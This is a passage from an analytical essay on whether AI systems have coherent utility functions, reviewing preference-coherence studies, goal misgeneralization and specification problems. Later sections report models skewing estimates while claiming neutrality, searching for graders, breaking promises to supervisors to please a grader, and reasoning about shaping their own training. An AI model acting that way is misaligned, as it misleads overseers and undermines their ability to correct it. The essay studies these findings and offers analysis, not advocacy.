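However, Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's choices between $1,000 now and more money later fitted *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward r after t months is worth r/(1 + kt), and that the fit improved with scale. Suppose k is 0.1. Then $1,000 now is worth more than $1,500 in six months, which is worth $938. But if both payments are five years further away, they are worth $143 and $197, so the larger one is preferred. An agent that always discounts this way from the present would plan to wait for the larger payment, then change its mind as the smaller one came due. Mazeika and colleagues did not test for such reversals, but if larger models really discount like this, they are no more coherent than smaller ones in that respect.

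Questions about pairs also cannot test whether the odds between two options stay the same when more options are added. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gives this as one of the conditions under which a standard random utility model can count as revealing preferences. If a language model chooses tea four times as often as coffee, it should still do so when water is also offered.

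### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The best-known results in *Utility Engineering* are its exchange rates, by which GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and ten Christian lives for one atheist life. GPT-4o also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Nobody asked GPT-4o to name these rates, and Mazeika and colleagues say that it might deny them if someone did. They calculated them from its answers about different numbers of lives, by fitting a curve for each group:

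utility of saving N lives = a ln N + b

Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. Since ln 10 is about 2.3, ten American lives then have the same utility as one Japanese life. If a is 0.5 instead, the same gap in b makes one Japanese life worth a hundred American ones. A large exchange rate can therefore come from a modest preference between countries if the model's answers depend little on the number of lives.

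The wording of the question allows another explanation. It describes the options as observations and asks which "implied state of the world" the model prefers, so a model might be ranking what each observation suggests about the world rather than the lives themselves.

These doubts concern what the rates mean, but the answers themselves are stable. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the fitted utilities stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put the questions after long passages of computer code, so something consistent is producing the answers. If it is a set of values in the sense that worries Mazeika and colleagues, it should also affect what models do outside questionnaires.

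### Models that have to do what they choose

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. For example, a model might choose between converting 40 or 80 numbers to Roman numerals, and then have to start converting them. After controlling for output length, models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks than for creative ones, such as inventing metaphors. This gap was wider in more capable models. All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Other things being equal, the average model would choose such a question over a harmless one about one time in seven.

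More capable models again had fewer cycles. On a set of everyday questions, the correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.67. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding, using newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and choices that had at least some consequence.

However, some of the cycles came from the order in which the options were listed. Suppose a model finds three tasks equally attractive and always takes the one listed first. If it sees X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X, its choices will form a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues treat such habits as a model's way of expressing indifference when it has to pick a letter. They average over both orders, which turns these choices into ties and makes the fitted function predict better. Wang and colleagues count the cycles as incoherent whatever their cause.

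When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position habits, the correlation for everyday questions weakened to −0.60. For work tasks from many occupations, it shrank to −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. So part of the apparent growth in coherence comes from better models being less influenced by which option comes first. That is an improvement, but choosing by position doesn't necessarily show incoherent values, since a person might take the nearest of three identical apples simply because they have no preference among them.

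### Value ladders

A stricter test changes the options themselves. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and made a *value ladder* from each, with three worse versions below the original and three better ones above. Slides of the same title from MINT, the lab behind the paper, give an example in which the original outcome is that a human is happy for ten minutes. The bottom rung is a faint flicker of contentment, and the top rung is the most intense happiness of the person's life.

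When models compared two rungs of the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. The researchers then compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, such as saving one alligator from death. If a model prefers ordinary happiness to mild happiness, it should choose ordinary happiness over the alligator at least as often as it chooses mild happiness. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, an open model, failed this test twice on the happiness ladder. It chose the human's happiness less often at the fourth rung than at the third, and less often at the seventh than at the sixth.

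Each set of seven comparisons with one alternative gives a curve, which passes if it never falls from one rung to the next. Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of curves passed. Ajayi and colleagues found no clear improvement with model size, but the GPT-5.4 models' curves passed more often when the models could reason before answering.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without reasoning | With reasoning | Curves with a clear upward trend, without reasoning | With reasoning |
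|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The right-hand columns complicate this finding. A completely flat curve passes the test, so a model that always saves the alligator, however happy the human would be, gets a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and also unusually flat curves. Reasoning made clear upward trends less common in all six models, so some of the improvement may come from models that chose the same side at every rung. The test can also be too strict. A model that chooses one rung over the alligator 90% of the time and the next rung 70% of the time fails, even though it prefers both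 to the alligator and its majority choices therefore contain no cycle.

The ranking of models is therefore less informative than the failures. Pass rates were lowest for religion and personal freedom, so Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are least coherent on subjects where their training texts disagree. But religion had only one ladder and personal freedom only three, so the pattern may not be reliable.

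### Good predictions with frequent failures

In the same experiment, a simple function also predicted the model's choices well. Ajayi and colleagues fitted the function to 80% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest. They paired trials in which the model had chosen the rung with trials in which it had chosen the alternative. In 91.8% of pairs, the function gave a higher probability of choosing the rung to the trial in which the model had chosen it. With the rungs shuffled, the figure was 66.4%, so the order of the rungs helped to predict the choices.

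A model can score well on prediction and badly on the curves because the prediction score is an average over many choices, while a curve needs all six of its steps to go the right way. If each step independently has a 92% chance of doing so, the chance that all six do is only about 61% (0.92⁶).

Most pairs of outcomes are easy to predict. Nearly any model will prefer a cure for a disease to a kayak, so such pairs raise the score of any sensible utility function. When two outcomes are close in value, a slight change in wording can outweigh the difference between them. The held-back questions are also of the same kind as those used for fitting, so they may not expose a function that fails on other kinds of questions.

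On Dennett's view, 91.8% is a respectable success, and an observer who ignored the fitted function would discard useful information. Someone who needs the model to avoid exploitation should be less satisfied, because a dealer running a money pump doesn't choose questions at random and needs to find only one cycle in the model's preferences.

### Costs and deadlines

The least reliable results come from questions in which the model itself has something to lose. *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) had models play a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The stated goal was to get as many points as possible. In five versions, choosing 3 also brought a penalty for the model: shutdown, deletion, less computing power, restricted abilities or more human oversight. The prompt rated the penalty from 0 to 10. In a sixth version, choosing 2 brought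 free time. *Beyond Mimicry* ran each version 50 times at each rating.

Eight models and six versions made 48 combinations. The model's choices changed systematically with the rating in 23 of them. Only five showed what Mikaelson and colleagues count as meaningful coherence (the percentage in their introduction implies four), and 26 showed no detectable trade-off.

The 26 combinations are weak evidence against a utility function. A model that always chose 3 could have a coherent utility function that gives no weight to being shut down, or gives more weight to following the instruction to collect points. One that never chose 3 could have a coherent utility function that treats even a mild penalty as unacceptable. It is also unclear what being deleted at 4 out of 10 would involve. The 22 combinations in which the researchers found unstable transitions between choices are better evidence, since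 a single trade-off between points and the penalty should produce at most one switch.

A test with a clearer right answer gives more support to the view that coherence grows with capability. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, had a stable preference when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it chose the payment that would come too late about half the time, depending mainly on where the options appeared.

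Of the 30 models tested, only leading ones, such as the Claude models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the payment that would arrive before the deadline at least 95% of the time. But the smaller Claude models apparently did so by following a simple rule that stopped working at longer deadlines. Where the rule worked, it was indistinguishable from a preference for money that arrives in time.

### Whether preferences work as incentives

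If a model really prefers one outcome to another, it might work harder for the one it prefers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. They first repeated the forced choices for political policies and for saving people of different religions, people from different countries, and animals of different species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices.

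They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged the two pieces without knowing what the sponsor had promised. The researchers also made three comparisons that did not depend on the fitted utilities.

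| First version | Second version | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do excellent work | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The 51.2% figure is indistinguishable from chance. A plea for good work did improve the writing, so the models had room to improve when offered a prize, and the judges could detect improvement.

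This result matters for the exchange rates because the prizes included saving the lives of people from particular countries and religions. A model whose answers ranked one nationality far above another did not write better essays to save the people it ranked higher. The test didn't include GPT-4o, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. Even so, the result counts against treating the fitted function as a goal that a model pursues whenever it has the chance. On the predictive view, the function still describes how models answer a certain kind of question.

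Models wrote worse when success would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals, which shows that outcomes can affect their work. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so this may be a learned response to harmful requests rather than a calculation about results.

### Values that affect answers anyway

Other experiments show that models' values can influence tasks where those values should be irrelevant. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. In one task, a user wants an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentions a bet with a friend that will send money to a good cause if the estimate is on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it is on the other. Most models shifted their estimates towards the side that helped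 the good cause.

In one run, the good cause would benefit only if Claude Opus 4.6's estimate was below 40 million. The model began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while writing that it was ignoring the bet. An observer could have predicted the direction of the error better from the cause the model favoured than from its account of its own reasoning.

In most of these tasks, Betley and colleagues inferred the values from the same behaviour that the values were supposed to explain. Their most useful test for the present question avoided this by asking models which leisure activities they preferred, and separately asking them to choose between two activities at random for a user who couldn't decide. The GPT and Gemini models, and some of the Claude models, tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, even when they had a clock they could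 have used to choose randomly.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and Ackerman. Most of the prizes in the writing competition involved saving one group or another, whereas the giraffe bet set a good cause against a bad one. The way to help also differed, since a model can move money to a good cause just by giving a lower number but has to write better throughout to win a competition. A strong preference may tip a close decision without making the model try harder. The two studies also used mostly different models, which could instead explain the different results. In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues did find that models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

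The preferences an observer infers can also depend on the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied that every model cared a great deal about the environment, but the choices implied much less concern. In the games, models also gave less weight to their partner's payoff than their answers implied. As with the mouse that is sometimes hungry, an observer could still fit a single utility function by treating the setting as part of each outcome. But the questions were asked to learn how models would play the games, and the answers would then reveal little about that.

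A poor choice may also come from a false belief, as with the drone that had a bad map. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) tries to separate mistaken beliefs from wrong preferences by asking models what they believe and then estimating the utilities that would explain their choices given those beliefs. The models fell short of maximising expected utility, but the method could still attribute some of the harm from their choices to each cause. Diagnosing errors in this way is a modest use of a utility function, and it doesn't require the function to fit perfectly.

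### Systematic and random errors

When a model does something its developers didn't want, it may be pursuing the wrong goal consistently or behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the balance between the two by splitting errors into bias and variance:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues call the share of a model's error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 90 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0%. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half is right on average, so it has no bias and a variance of 100. Its total error is the same as the first model's, but its error-incoherence is 100%.

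The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually sampling at least 30 answers to each. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the more erratic it was, meaning that a larger share of its errors was random. The difficulty of the questions explains only part of this, because a model's longer attempts at the same question were also more erratic than its shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones were less erratic on easy questions, but on the hardest ones they were as erratic as smaller models or slightly more so.

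In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface, much like the square-root program. As the networks got larger, they came closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This fits the suggestion by Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, that more intelligent entities are less coherent. But the random share of error can rise even as random error falls. If squared bias falls from 4 to 0.5 and variance falls from 4 to 1.5, the random share rises from 50% to 75%.

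Random errors also differ from inconsistent preferences. A student who wants to pass an exam but doesn't know an answer may guess differently each time without changing goals. In the terms used for Tom, the noise may be in the planner rather than the utility function. Averaging several answers reduced the variance without changing the bias, which is consistent with this explanation.

The choice of tasks also limits the conclusion. Hägele and colleagues needed questions with clear right answers, and they believe the training objectives for these tasks were close to what the developers intended. The tasks were therefore unlikely to reveal the effects of training a model towards the wrong objective. The researchers expect random errors and failures to learn the training objective to shrink as models improve. They worry that where developers have specified the wrong objective, most of the remaining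 error would come from that mistake.

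## Whether an AI system's goals can be specified as a utility function

To avoid specifying the wrong objective, developers need to know what would make one right. They would have to write a function that ranks outcomes acceptably, and the system they train would have to adopt it.

### One simple goal

Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* (2007) describes meeting people who believe they have found the one simple utility function that a superintelligent AI needs, such as maximising complexity. When asked what would happen to a mother's love for her children, a supporter of this goal answers that the AI would notice how complex the relationship is and encourage it.

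Yudkowsky replies that an AI really searching for complexity wouldn't stop there, because it would check whether anything else was more complex. His reply suggests testing any proposed goal by considering something good that the goal supposedly protects and checking whether a search for the goal alone would stop at it.

Suppose the AI measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, as Armstrong and Mindermann did for explanations. A long record of coin tosses scores very high, because almost no such record has a description much shorter than the record itself. An AI in charge of a family's house could raise its score by filling the rooms with machines that toss coins and record the results. If the person who proposed the goal objects, they value the family for something other than its complexity.

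Supporters of the goal also defend complexity by saying that it would lead to love, which suggests that complexity isn't all they value. If it were, they would say that love is good because it makes the world more complex. Yudkowsky mentions happiness and genetic fitness as other such goals in *Fake Fake Utility Functions* (2007). Someone who accepted everything that a pure search for happiness might lead to, including drugs that replaced friendship, would pass the test. This would show only that they had described their own values correctly, and other people might still find those values appalling.

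Someone who claims to value only complexity can be wrong about their own values, and an AI built to their description would do things they hate. A post hoc utility function has a different fault. It can never be wrong, because it assigns 1 to whatever the system does, even if the system is a stopped clock.

Yudkowsky objects to short utility functions because he thinks people have many separate values that can't be derived from each other. Leaving out a single value could be disastrous. For example, an AI might give people everything they want except control over their own lives. He does not object to utility functions in general, since they can contain any number of terms.

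### Four populations

Adding more terms doesn't always help. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that for some decisions about human lives, every possible function conflicts with strong moral intuitions. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about comparing populations. The simplest one can be illustrated with four populations, where any welfare above 0 means a life worth living:

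| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a million others at 1 |
| C | 1,001,000 people, all at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people, all at 3 |

Many people would accept each of these judgements:

- B is no worse than A, because the original people are better off and the others have lives worth living.
- C is at least as good as B, because it is perfectly equal and nearly everyone gains. (If a million extra people are too few to make this convincing, a larger number can replace them.)
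- D is better than C, because everyone is better off.
- A is at least as good as D, because life in A is excellent and life in D is barely worth living.

The first three judgements together imply that D is better than A, which contradicts the fourth. The four judgements form a cycle, like the majority preferences of the three voters, so any utility function must violate at least one of them. Total welfare is 100,000 in A and about 3 million in D, so a function that ranks outcomes by total welfare violates the fourth judgement. Average welfare is 100 in A and about 1.1 in B, so a function that ranks them by average welfare violates the first.

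Eckersley thinks this matters for systems that allocate doctors' time or control weapons, because these systems trade some people's lives and welfare against others'. He argues that learning the function from people's choices wouldn't help, because their choices would contain the same cycle. A weighted sum of total and average welfare wouldn't help either, because with a weighting that seems sensible today, the total would far outweigh the average if technology allowed a much larger population. Developers could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley considers this irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept.

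Eckersley recommends that such systems be uncertain about their objectives. One way is to leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, as Nadia did with her jobs. Leaving only one pair unranked isn't enough, because a system that is sure of the first three judgements is committed to preferring D to A. He proves that at least two of the comparisons in any such cycle must be uncertain.

Another way is to give each comparison a probability. Every complete ranking of the four populations breaks at least one of the four judgements, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/4 or more. Eckersley's other theorem generalises this to a cycle of n judgements, where at least one probability must be 1/n or more. A system could then act when it was confident enough and ask a person when it wasn't.

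The argument doesn't show that nobody can write such a function, because total welfare is one, and some philosophers accept its implications. Uncertainty doesn't remove the difficulty. A hospital with one free bed will give it to somebody or leave it empty, whether or not its software can rank the patients, and Eckersley admits that none of the ways to act under such uncertainty is ideal. If the software averaged the scores that rival moral theories gave each outcome, it would be maximising a single function again.

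Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would usually tolerate other agents, while those certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower them. He proves neither conjecture. An agent unsure which of several objectives is right might still accumulate money and computing power, because both would help it achieve most of those objectives.

### From a written objective to a learned one

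Developers might still settle on an objective and use it as the reward function in training. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that the trained system will probably not come to pursue reward. In his example, a person trains an AI to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button whenever it succeeds. Each press strengthens the computations that led to success, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up.

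An AI that later learns what the button does has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing it would strengthen the AI's tendency to press buttons, which training has not taught it to seek. Turner adds that an intelligent AI would have a reason to avoid pressing the button, because a version of itself that cared about the button would put away less rubbish.

Turner argues that training systems to get high reward need not produce systems that want reward. Training, he says, selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. He adds that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their goal.

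He makes an exception for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward. Some learning algorithms also provably reach the reward-maximising policy, but only under conditions such as trying every action often enough, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. *Two notions of a goal* separates the states that an agent aims for from the measure of success by which it learns. If a system stops learning when its training ends, only the states it aims for still guide its behaviour.

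### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports early experimental evidence that a correct reward function isn't enough to give an agent the intended goal. The agents were trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies to reach a coin. They received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

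A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how easily an observer could miss this. A trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, which looks like partial success. But a program that always moved right, sometimes also moving up or down, got it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent jumped repeatedly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

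Langosco and colleagues found the same problem when they trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the runs they counted. The reward function had been correct for every training maze, but those mazes never showed whether colour or shape mattered.

In a third game, an agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value the keys, which were only a means to the reward.

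These agents showed the ambiguity in Hubinger and colleagues' hypothetical red-door example, and more varied training reduced it. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. In both cases, the reward function stayed the same and only the levels changed.

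### Models that track the grader

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which had no information about their training, language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed this case.

In 2025 researchers reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like a test of alignment. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) traced such remarks to a stage of reinforcement learning before any safety training. Over this stage, the model reasoned more about what the task rewarded and who might be checking, and it searched its files for a grader more often.

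A model's reasoning about a grader doesn't prove that the grader influences what the model does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this influence by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents implying that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

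| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version of the model mostly followed the grader's preference, whatever the leadership preferred. The researchers had to make the two preferences conflict because a model that learns only what a grader likes may reasonably infer that its developers like it too. They conveyed the preferences through documents because a model that read the grader's preference in its instructions might suspect a test.

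The trend was similar for harmless matters of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. Their choices changed comparatively little when the conflict did not involve the grader.

This is evidence against Turner's expectation that reward would be at most a minor motive. He defined a reward optimiser as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing it without reward. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it usually gave up the task, which comes close to that definition. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model pursued approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. The saved versions also predate safety training, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

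A model that seeks approval hasn't adopted the developers' objective either. It does what they want only while it expects a grader to reward it, and its behaviour without a grader is hard to predict. Newer models also keep track of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

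### Reasoning about what training will do

A system that understands its training might also try to influence what the training turns it into. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes this pattern in a newer relative of GLM-4.5, the model that failed on the value ladders. While reading transcripts of ordinary tests for Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoning that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. It sometimes considered what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. Nobody had tried to elicit this, and the tests didn't mention training.

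In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect goals its developers don't want, by behaving well in training so that training doesn't change those goals. Their best guess is that this reasoning developed from reasoning about graders and rewards. OpenAI's *Update-aware reasoning in an internal OpenAI model* reports similar reasoning during training, including cases where the model asked for a negative reward or for its outputs to be left out of training.

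This resembles Turner's AI that doesn't press the button so that it will go on caring about rubbish. A model that reasons this way treats reward as something that will change it, and might accept less reward to avoid an unwelcome change. The transcripts are only examples, and a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine what it does. But these examples make it harder to assume that more training on a better objective will always correct a wrong goal.

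Researchers have begun to measure how training shapes a model instead of assuming the result. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for identifying which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works on large models, developers may be able to notice during training that a model is learning to please its grader.

### Values in prose

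Developers of language models now write down much of what they want in ordinary language. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents OpenAI's Model Spec as its formal framework for how models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a reorganised version with five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. The company also removed much of its detailed guidance on style, because it thinks more capable models need to use judgement in situations the instructions don't cover.

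A list like this ranks some considerations above others but doesn't specify how much of one to give up for another. Suppose a user asks whether her father would have lived if she had called an ambulance sooner, and the true answer is yes. The model has to decide how to combine honesty and care in its reply. A utility function would have fixed that tradeoff in advance, whether or not it was a good one.

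Prose is also easier to revise than a utility function. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* notes that OpenAI writes its spec for models at most three months away, and that Anthropic expects to change the equivalent document for Claude. It argues that these documents may still influence much later models. By contrast, one reader of Yudkowsky's essay complained that an agent maximising a fixed utility function would never knowingly change it, whatever it learned about the world.

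However, writing values down, whether in prose or as a reward function, doesn't give a model those values. To use the spec in reinforcement learning, developers have to turn judgements about a model's replies into scores, so the model is again trained on a numerical objective. OpenAI points out in its study of metagaming that a model could get through alignment training by working out what the grader rewards, without being motivated by the spec.

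Many of these scores come from preferences, for example from asking people which of two replies is better. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They warn that this can reduce complicated ideas, which differ between cultures, to choices between two options. If a reader prefers the gentler of two replies to the grieving daughter, the record doesn't show whether he thought it kinder, found it better written, or missed that it was false.

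The review also objects that developers increasingly replace human judges with language models, which leaves people fewer ways to dispute the values a system learns. The count of papers shows that researchers have often assumed, without argument, that preferences can represent values, but it can't show that this assumption is false.

### The case for writing the function down

Defenders of explicit utility functions can accept much of this criticism. They don't have to reduce everything to one simple goal, because a function can include as many terms as people have values. They can also argue that visible trade-offs are better than hidden ones. Britain's National Health Service, for example, values treatments by the years of life they add, weighted by the quality of those years. A treatment that gives ten years at half of full health scores 5, so it ranks above one that gives four years in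 full health, which scores 4. Someone who thinks the patient's condition deserves a weight of 0.3 can dispute the 0.5 directly, and with that change the first treatment scores 3 and ranks lower. If two hospitals were told only to consider both length and quality of life, they might treat similar patients differently, with no stated weights to explain the difference.

Eckersley replies that the impossibility theorems apply to this measure too. But they apply equally to a committee that is willing to rank every pair of outcomes, so a defender can say that the function exposes an existing conflict.

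The function also doesn't have to list human values. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested giving an AI the single goal of interpreting instructions correctly, so that it would ask questions whenever it was unsure what people meant. Another reader replied that this requires a lot of knowledge. An AI that understood only the words "get grandma out of the burning house" might fire her out with an ejector seat. Current language models would understand the request. OpenAI's decision to base its spec on faithfulness to human intent resembles the first reader's suggestion. An AI can still understand what people want without being motivated to provide it, a difficulty that Yudkowsky's readers also raised.

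That difficulty is smaller where designers build the part of a system that makes the choices. The robot taxi that scores each route for time, cost and comfort uses the function its designers wrote. Turner's argument concerns systems that learn how to choose, so it doesn't apply here. The taxi can still go wrong if its map is out of date or the designers left safety out of the function. But they can correct either mistake by editing the program, and fairly few things matter on a taxi ride.
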